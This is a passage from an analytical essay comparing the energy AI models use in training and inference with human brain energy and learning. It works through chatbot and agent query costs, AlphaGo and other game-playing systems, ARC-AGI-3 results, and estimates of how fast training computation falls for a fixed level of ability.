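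*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) uses a similar formula for distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. The small model can make up for the energy used in the extra training by using less energy per token. Measured inference energy was 0.68 joules per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.44 joules for one with 13 billion, so it would take about 4.7 million tokens to recover each extra kilowatt-hour of training. But the distilled 7-billion model scored only 0.78 for quality, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary 13-billion model, so it was not a substitute and the break-even calculation did not apply. Likewise, the 7 billion hours count only if the model's work is as good as the person's.

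### Why each person has to learn again

The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 11 minutes, during which a server drawing 6.5 kW would use 1.2 kilowatt-hours. Each additional human brain uses about 3,000 times as much energy by adulthood.

Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, attributes the difference to hardware. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precisely made chips, but the same model can run on any of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. Analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages, could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device, as a brain does. He calls this mortal computation because what the device learned would work only on that device and would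 be lost with it. A younger device could learn by imitating an older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review, reports that engineers already run into this problem. Analog chips can store a network's parameters as electrical conductances, but the devices vary and engineers cannot set them exactly. The stored values therefore differ from the intended ones, which makes the network less accurate, and each chip needs its own correction. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that giving up copying is worthwhile because it substantially reduces energy use and hardware costs.

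If Hinton is right, the brain's low power use and the need to educate every child come from the same design. Comparing one brain with one training run then includes the benefit of that design (20 W) but omits its main drawback, that each of eight billion people has to learn separately.

Hinton also says that copying speeds up learning. Thousands of identical copies can each read different data, then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy gains from what all of them read. A Korean opinion article, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that this misleads the public, because today's chatbots do not learn from their users during conversations, and copies on different machines do not compute identical results, since chips and software handle rounding differently. Both points are correct, and the first is a fair complaint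 about Hinton's remark in interviews that copies share what they know "instantly". But amortizing the training energy only requires that a copy work about as well as the original.

Books and teachers also spread some of the energy of human learning, because they save people from having to discover things for themselves. Each person still has to spend energy learning those things. Suppose an author spends 2,000 hours on a textbook, using 40 kWh of brain energy, and a million people each spend ten hours reading it. The writing energy is 0.04 Wh per reader, as small a share as any model's. Each reader also uses 200 Wh to read the book, however many readers there are, for a total of 200 MWh.

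### More copies justify more training

Because of copying, it makes sense to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, as Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* argues. Its model of the trade-off shows by how much. For many tasks, a developer can train a model for longer and then use less computation per answer, or the reverse. In the simplest version, ten times the training computation allows a tenth of the inference computation for the same result, so:

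work done = training computation × inference computation

For an amount of work W and training computation T, inference takes W ÷ T, so training and inference together take T + W ÷ T. This total is smallest when T is the square root of W, where training and inference use equal amounts of computation. A developer who expects 100 times as much work should therefore train with ten times the computation, which reduces the total per unit of work to a tenth.

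The developer thus used part of the 310 GWh because it expected many users, and that part is little evidence of how efficiently the model learns. A developer who needed one worker for 80,000 hours would choose a much smaller training run.

The rule is rough. Epoch AI says the trade-off usually holds only over a few powers of ten, and its exact rate is very uncertain. Developers also care more about cost and quality than about electricity. Still, the predicted even split is not far from a Google figure quoted in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026). At Google, inference took about three-fifths of the energy used for machine learning. The review of analog computing gives a higher share for inference, more than 90% for models in use at large scale.

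### How long a model stays in use

A person uses their education for 40 years or more. Epoch AI points out that a trained model does not wear out, but developers soon replace it. GPT-4o had been available for nine months when Epoch AI made its estimate in early 2025, already much longer than the roughly three months its training took.

The lifetime matters as much as the number of users. The table shows the training share per query for a 310 GWh run:

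| Queries a day | In use for 3 months | 9 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 34 Wh | 11 Wh | 2.8 Wh |
| 1 billion | 3.4 Wh | 1.1 Wh | 0.28 Wh |

The trillion queries used to calculate the 0.31 Wh figure are therefore optimistic for any model that its developer retires within a year. To reach 7 billion hours in nine months, a model would have to do 26 million hours of work a day, the output of more than 3 million people working eight-hour shifts.

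Some of what a model learned remains useful after it is retired, because developers use the output of older models to train newer ones. The methods they worked out also carry over. This reuse is the best argument for spreading development energy over several generations instead of assigning it all to one. If the final training run used 10 to 23% of the total, assigning all the development energy to Grok 4 would raise its training energy per query, over a trillion queries, from 0.31 Wh to between 1.3 and 3.1 Wh. The break-even point would move from 7 billion hours to between 30 and 70 billion.

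### What one query uses

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4o is the most fully explained. It assumes an answer of 500 tokens, about a page of text, and a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the answer takes 10^14 FLOP. An H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a second at full speed, but chips that serve users reach only about 10% of full speed, so it takes a second. With cooling and other equipment the chip accounts for up to 1,500 W, and on average for about 70% of that:

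1,500 W × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 J ≈ 0.3 Wh

The older figure of 3 Wh per query, which Alex de Vries published in 2023, assumed answers four times as long and less efficient chips. Epoch AI's own range runs from 0.1 to 4 Wh, depending on the assumptions. Google's figure for a typical Gemini text prompt is 0.24 Wh, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*

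None of these includes training. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for models like GPT-4o draw 20 to 25 MW for about three months, which is 44 to 55 GWh. Spread over nine months at a billion messages a day, that would add just under 0.2 Wh to the 0.3 Wh used to answer each message, for a total of about 0.5 Wh. This assumes that GPT-4o answered every message, although ChatGPT also ran other models. Google's three-fifths share for inference would give the same total, since 0.3 Wh is three-fifths of 0.5 Wh.

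In July 2026 Ostrovsky estimated that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Subtracting the 2025 figure doesn't give that share, because the models and the messages differ. But in these estimates, the training share for a popular chatbot is about as large as the inference energy, and both are small. An American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

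Measured energy per query is often higher on research computers, because they handle few requests at a time. Epoch AI cites a test in which BLOOM used about 4 Wh per query on a lightly used cluster. Commercial services process many people's requests together on the same chips, which draw little more power for a full batch than for a small one.

### How agents raise the figure

Agents are a different matter. A chatbot usually runs the model once per message. An agent runs it again and again, to plan, search, use other software and check the results, and often has to read back through a long record of its work each time. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) argues that an organization can't estimate its electricity use by multiplying the number of requests by the energy of a typical chat. *TokWatt* shows the size of the gap:

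| Use | Reference value | Range | Estimates behind the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 Wh | 7 |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 Wh | 0.97 to 3.2 Wh | 3 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 Wh | 41 to 1,200 Wh | 2 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200 to 5,900 Wh | 2 |

The agent rows are weakly supported, as the last column shows, and rest on individual users' records. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, calculated the energy per token from Epoch AI's estimates for chat and applied it to the token counts from his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His estimate was about 1,300 Wh a day, which Hunner (2026) equates to 3.7% of the average American's electricity use. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*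 uses the same kind of calculation and estimates 3,000 Wh for an average day, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the energy a model needs to reuse text it has already processed, which could be 1 to 25% of the energy needed to process it from scratch.

A day of coding agents at 2,150 Wh uses about as much energy as the food an adult eats in a day.

Longer reasoning also raises the figure. Yang and Armour measured 86 open models and found that switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied the chips' energy use by 3.7 on average. The typical gain in test score was 4.5 points, and 8 of the 44 models they tested with the mode both on and off scored lower with it on. Tokens late in a long answer took two to five times as much energy as early ones, because the stored record of the text grows and leaves chip memory for fewer simultaneous requests.

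Dividing training energy by the number of queries assigns as much to a one-line answer as to a day of programming. Dividing it in proportion to inference energy is fairer. With Google's split between training and inference energy, a 150 Wh agent task would be assigned about 100 Wh of training energy, and a short chat answer about 0.2 Wh.

Energy per use also depends on what counts as a use. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) tested Mistral Small 24B, which finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per correct one. Anyone claiming that a model has done 7 billion hours of human work would have to exclude the failed tasks and subtract the hours people spent finding them.

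A shift toward reasoning models also weakens the advantage of copying. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model's ability depends on heavy computation for each answer, every copy needs more hardware and developers can run fewer copies at once. More of the energy is then used anew for each answer, as it is for a person.

### When cheap uses multiply

The energy per use can fall while total energy rises, and amortization makes this almost automatic. With 310 GWh for training and 0.34 Wh per query:

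| Queries | Energy per query | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3.4 Wh | 344 GWh |
| 1 trillion | 0.65 Wh | 650 GWh |
| 10 trillion | 0.37 Wh | 3,710 GWh |

Nothing in the table became more efficient between one row and the next. The energy per query fell only because people asked more.

Real efficiency gains can have a similar result if they make a service cheap enough that people use much more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the energy per use halves, total energy use falls only if the number of uses less than doubles. *Energy per Successful Goal* gives a financial example. Uber's price per token halved over a year, but its token use grew by 450%, so its spending nearly tripled. It used up its annual AI budget within months.

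That example doesn't show that the lower price caused the growth. Coding agents also became much more useful over the same period, and Uber might have bought nearly as many tokens at the old price. Either way, the industry's total is growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did nearly twice as much of this work. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and more users have outweighed the savings, although AI accounts for only a few percent of American electricity use.

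The rebound also affects the comparison with people, because the figure of 7 billion hours is based on the assumption that the model does work people would otherwise have done. If it mostly answers questions that nobody would have paid a person to answer, its energy per hour of work still looks better than a brain's, but it replaces little human work and most of its electricity use is additional.

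## Game champions and game-playing systems

A person and a program play a game by the same rules, so researchers can compare the energy and practice each needed to reach a given score. By contrast, it is hard to say how much human work a chatbot has done, because nobody scores people and chatbots on the same scale.

### The claim that AlphaGo used a megawatt

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It won by four games to one, as Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, recorded. Writers often describe the match as a contest between 1 megawatt and 20 watts. The claim seems to go back to Jacques Mattheij's *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, a blog post from the week after the match. Mattheij assumed that AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs, and that each of them drew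 200 W:

(1,920 + 280) × 200 W = 440 kW

He still put the total at about 1 MW and did not explain the difference. Cooling and other equipment would account for it only if they more than doubled the power.

Even 440 kW is probably too high, because DeepMind was probably counting cores as CPUs, and several cores share one chip. DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, published two months before the match, described a version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. According to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*, that was about 25 times as many CPUs as the single-computer version had. The single computer therefore had about 48, and hardly any computer has 48 separate processor chips. At about 10 W per core, Mattheij's hardware would have drawn about 75 kW.

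The program that beat Lee also ran on different chips. It used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Silver and Hassabis's chart shows about 10 kW for the 48 TPUs, a figure based on the chips' rated power, not a measurement.

| Estimate | Hardware | Power | Multiple of 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattheij's total | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 1 MW | 50,000 |
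| Kaushik Roy of Purdue University | | 300 kW | 15,000 |
| The same CPUs counted as cores | 1,920 cores, 280 GPUs | 75 kW | 3,800 |
| DeepMind's chart, version of October 2015 | 176 GPUs | over 40 kW | over 2,000 |
| DeepMind's chart, version that beat Lee | 48 TPUs | 10 kW | 500 |

Roy's figure comes from Malik (2018), who found it in a blog post. The last row is the best estimate because DeepMind knew which chips it had used, but it probably leaves out the CPUs and cooling. Five years after the match, *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) still compared Lee with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

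All these figures describe AlphaGo while it was playing and exclude its training, which finished before the match. The first game lasted about three and a half hours, so at 10 kW the program would have used 35 kWh, while Lee's brain used 70 Wh. At 1 MW the program would have used 3.5 MWh. That happens to equal what a brain uses in 20 years, but it is the energy for playing one game, not for learning Go. Lee's playing and learning are harder to separate, since he was probably still learning about AlphaGo during the game.

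Mattheij compared the match to a race between a runner and a Formula 1 car, and asked how long it would take a computer to beat the Go champion using no more power than a human. In chess, the move from a large machine to a low-power device took about 12 years. IBM's Deep Blue used 30 computers and 480 special chips to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz played about as well on a mobile phone.

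### The energy used to learn Go

AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), a proposal for computers made from lab-grown brain tissue, puts AlphaGo's training energy at 4 × 10^10 J, or 11 MWh, based on 50 GPUs running for four weeks. That implies about 330 W per GPU, which is reasonable for a chip of that time plus its share of the server. The duration matches DeepMind's 2016 paper, which describes three stages on 50 GPUs that took about three weeks, one day and one week.

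However, the figure is too low for the program that beat Lee. It covers the earlier version, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, and leaves out the electricity used to generate the 30 million practice games for the last stage of training. DeepMind trained the later version for several months.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind published the number of games but not the number of chips. A blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), worked out the number of machines from the games played in three days, an average of 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds of computing per move:

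4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

Each machine had four TPUs, 6,380 in total. The post equates their power use with that of 12,760 brains, which implies 40 W per TPU, while DeepMind's chart implies about 200 W. The three days of training therefore used between 18 and 92 MWh. If the machines played several games at once, they needed fewer chips and the true figure is lower. A 40-day run with a network twice as deep produced 29 million games, and the same method gives 220 to 1,090 MWh for that run.

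DeepMind did publish the number of chips it used for AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess, shogi and Go in the same way. AlphaZero played its practice games on 5,000 TPUs, and its chess training took about nine hours. At 40 to 200 W per TPU, the chess practice games used 1.8 to 9 MWh.

A professional player practices for perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 hours, during which a brain running at 20 W uses 0.2 to 1 MWh. In a 2007 study of 104 chess players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average to reach that level, but one had needed about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Lee turned professional at 12 and played AlphaGo at 33. If he practiced eight hours a day, 300 days a year, between those ages, he would have practiced for about 50,000 hours.

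| System | Training energy | Multiple of a professional's practice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version of October 2015 | 11 MWh | 11 to 55 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1.8 to 9 MWh | 2 to 45 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 18 to 92 MWh | 18 to 460 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 220 to 1,090 MWh | 220 to 5,500 |

These multiples are far below the 88,000 for Grok 4, even though the programs became stronger than any human player. The gap narrows further if the human total includes all the energy Lee's brain had used up to the match, about 5.8 MWh. After 36 hours of training, which used 9 to 46 MWh, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat him. That is two to eight times the energy his brain had used. The estimates for the programs leave out cooling and all the experiments before the final runs.

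The table also contradicts a larger claim in *Organoid intelligence*, that a machine needs 10^10 times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. The paper gets that number by multiplying how much more power the machine uses by how many more examples it needs. This assumes that a machine takes as long as a person on each example, but chips are much faster. By the paper's own figure for AlphaGo, the ratio for learning Go is at most 55.

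### How much practice each side needed

AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, which *Organoid intelligence* equates to 175 years of play at five hours a day. The programs that taught themselves played far more games. In the table below, a Go or chess game counts as two hours and a human career as 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of nonstop play.

| System | Practice | At human speed | Multiple of a human career |
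|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 1,100 years | 200 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 10,000 years | 1,800 |
| AlphaStar (*StarCraft II*) | | up to 200 years per agent | 35 |
| OpenAI Five (*Dota 2*) | | 45,000 years | 7,900 |

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played video games in which players act continuously and see only part of the map. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals. AlphaStar's figure is the lowest partly because it began by imitating recorded human games. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at *Dota 2* in April 2019, after ten months of training. Most professional video-game players are young and have practiced for much less than 50,000 hours, so the last two multiples are probably too low.

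In Go, as in language, the AI system practises more than a person but uses less energy per unit of practice. A person's brain uses 40 Wh during a two-hour game. AlphaGo Zero used between 4 and 19 Wh per practice game, but it played 200 times as many games as a professional could, so it used more energy in total.

Running the game can also take a lot of electricity. In 2018 OpenAI said it was training OpenAI Five on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and most of the cores were running copies of *Dota 2*. At 5 to 10 W each, the cores would have drawn about a megawatt, so ten months of training would have used several gigawatt-hours. Go takes almost no computing to simulate, and a human *Dota 2* player does not need thousands of copies of the game running.

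### Atari games with two hours of practice

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. For each game, they trained a separate copy on 50 million frames, equivalent to 38 days of continuous play. The professional human tester used for comparison practiced each game for about two hours. DQN had about 450 times as much practice and reached at least three-quarters of the tester's score in 29 of the games.

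Researchers then tried to learn from less. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a test, now known as Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. It covers 26 games and reports each result on a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%:

score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

| System | Year | Average over 26 games | Median game |
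|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (Kaiser and colleagues) | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

The averages are higher than the medians because the programs do extremely well in a few games. EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human tester in the median game. It learns a model of the game that predicts the result of each action, and it practices partly inside that model. Within six years of DQN, programs could reach a score similar to a person's with no more playing time.

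These programs still need more energy than a person. They learn from only two hours of play partly by going over the same two hours again and again, which takes extra computation. BBF takes several hours on one GPU to learn each game. If it runs for six hours at 400 W, it uses 2.4 kWh, about 60 times the 40 Wh that the tester's brain uses in two hours.

The tester had also learned useful things before those two hours. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or enemies by appearance. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. People learn Atari games quickly partly because they already know what a ladder is for, while these programs began with random parameters.

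### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a player learns a game that nobody has seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organization, released it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of colored cells and receives no instructions. By acting and watching what changes, the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each level compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline:

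level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones, and a program earns only a small bonus for beating the baseline.

The foundation set the baseline by having ten members of the public try each game once, for at most 30 minutes. The baseline for a level is the middle result among those who completed it. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten finished every level of each game. Many of the others did not finish, and the baseline leaves out their results on the levels they did not complete.

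The best frontier model scored 0.5% at launch. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several levels of reasoning, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
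|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness uses two OpenAI features that save the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With those features and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

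The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same minimal setup. The 99.9% score is arguably better for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize is stricter, holding that a truly general system should be able to solve the games with its own notes alone. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a successor had reached 100%, only slightly above 99.9%.

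With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a trained model can now learn some new tasks from as little experience as a person. But the test measures sample efficiency, not energy use. The foundation counts only actions that change the game, so a model can do any amount of computing between moves without losing points.

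ARC Prize's prices allow a rough estimate of the energy used. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a paid human tester attempted. ARC Prize puts the cost of the energy the tester's brain used at 0.067 cents per game. The model's price per game is about 500,000 times that, but it also covers chips, staff and profit, so the ratio is not a fair comparison of energy use. OpenAI has not published the electricity used. If electricity made up 1 to 5% of the price, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each game took 34 to 170 kWh. The tester's brain used about 3.3 Wh per game, so the model would have used 10,000 to 50,000 times as much, not counting the energy used to train it.

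The foundation's own competition sets a much tighter limit. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), each entry must finish within nine hours on one GPU. A GPU drawing 300 W for that long would use about 50 Wh on each of 55 games, only 15 times what a person's brain uses.

### Why results in games carry over poorly

AlphaZero needed a new training run for each game, starting from random parameters. The network that had learned chess could not play Go. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) reports that AlphaGo's power fell from 40 kW to about 1 kW in later versions, but the program could still do only one task. A person who learns Go uses the same brain to talk, cook and drive.

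A program can score highly in a game without learning what a human champion knows. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a program on the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change that would hardly matter to a person, the program played much worse. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games by luring it into a mistake that amateurs would avoid. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program without a computer's help.

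Hand-built aids transfer between games just as poorly. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the ARC-AGI-3 games raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation therefore keeps task-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard, where it wants to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared it.

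Human skill at games is narrow as well. In a well-known 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master remembered positions from real games far better than weaker players did, but lost the advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Similarly, fifty thousand hours of Go would not have prepared Lee to practice medicine. The ratios for Go and chess are therefore fair because they compare one narrow skill with another, but they provide little information about learning a language or a profession.

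Games differ most from fields such as medicine and teaching in how a learner can practice. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games because a computer can run the rules of Go exactly, with very little computation, and can always determine who won. Medicine and teaching have no such simulator, and a mistake can harm someone. ARC Prize notes a related limit of its own test, whose games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and does not claim that Astra has reached general human ability.

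## How training energy falls for a fixed level of ability

DeepMind's later Go programs used less power than the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and they beat it. Similarly, developers of language models can reach last year's scores with much less electricity each year, as Ostrovsky points out, although total electricity use keeps growing.

### Fewer operations and more efficient chips

The energy needed for a fixed score falls when the training run needs fewer operations or when the hardware does more of them per joule, and the two rates multiply:

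yearly fall in energy = yearly fall in FLOP needed × yearly rise in FLOP per joule

If the FLOP needed fall threefold and the hardware improves 1.4-fold, the energy falls 4.2-fold.

The hardware rate is easier to measure because manufacturers publish each chip's speed and power. At full speed, Nvidia's A100 (2020) does about 0.8 trillion FLOP per joule, the H100 (2022) about 1.4 trillion and the B200 (2024) about 2.5 trillion. Efficiency therefore rose by about 30% a year, a little below Epoch AI's estimate of 40% for AI hardware. Computation per dollar has grown at a similar rate, about 50% a year for six decades according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), but a chip's price depends on more than its electricity use.

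Some of the hardware gain comes from less precise arithmetic. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. Better cooling can add little, because a data center with a PUE of 1.2 would save only a sixth of its electricity by eliminating all overhead.

These rates fit the growth in total energy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Dividing by 1.4 gives energy growth of about 3.6-fold a year, close to the tripling that the trends in power and training time imply.

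### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training computation needed to reach a given score. The name is slightly misleading, because the measurements also include gains from better training data.

In an early measurement, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). That is about 1.7-fold a year.

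The usual estimate is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining. This rate is high for computer science, where better algorithms have often had the effect of doubling the available computing power every one to two years. It is also uncertain, because the researchers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objects that larger training runs tend to use better methods, and that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

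Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to overcome another problem, which is that models soon score close to 100% on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then assumed that:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from using more computation with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ mainly in size, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by:

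e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

The weak point of this estimate is k, which is based on only 12 models. Calculating k from Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall per year, and from Llama 3.1 alone a 20-fold fall. Including the statistical error for each generation widens the range to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so by this estimate slightly more than half of the improvement came from better methods and data, and the rest from larger training runs.

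### Catching up with an ability already reached

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher asked only how quickly the computation needed to reach a score falls after some model has first reached it.

He took training computation from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he listed the models that had reached it with less computation than any before and drew a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most fell 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

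The individual lines ranged from a 2-fold fall to a 30,000-fold one. The largest fall involves Grok 3, the first model to reach its level, apparently with far more computation than it needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, and a week is too short to develop a tenfold improvement. A critic in the comments on MIRI's post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were close, at 20-fold for Scher and about 13-fold for the critic.

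For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher. But it cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens for each answer. Some of the energy saved in training was instead used in inference, which Scher's measure does not include.

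Two later reviews give lower rates. Epoch AI's best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, giving the most weight to the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Source | Fall in computation per year | Range | What it measures |
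|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | The most capable models, without distilled ones |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | One researcher's judgment, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | Mainly running a model |

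The MIRI range is Scher's own, around an overall expectation of 20-fold. The ranges are so wide that none of these sources clearly contradicts another. A several-fold fall each year is a reasonable summary, and a more exact figure would be a guess.

### Why a score only stands in for ability

All of these rates depend on test scores, which developers can raise without raising ability to the same extent. Later developers know which benchmarks people will use and can train for them. Test questions also leak into training data over time. Both effects make new models look more efficient than they are. A single scale of ability also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

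Small differences in score can also produce absurd rates of decline. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, training computation would fall about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found much less progress on some skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they estimated the best score that open models reach for each amount of pretraining computation. The scores include the effects of whatever developers do to the model after pretraining. They fitted a curve to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. On four of six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science and reasoning, the best score for a given amount of computation hardly changed, but in mathematics it kept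 rising.

This is stronger evidence against the highest rates than against the lower ones. Most of the periods lasted three months. Over that time, a rate of 3-fold a year would save only a quarter of the computation, which might go unnoticed, while a rate of 60-fold would save almost two-thirds. The result also suggests that the rate depends on the skill. Developers have worked hard on mathematics, where a program can check the answers and they can train a model on millions of problems. Facts are harder to compress, and a model trained on less text learns fewer of them.

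### Repeating old results with less energy

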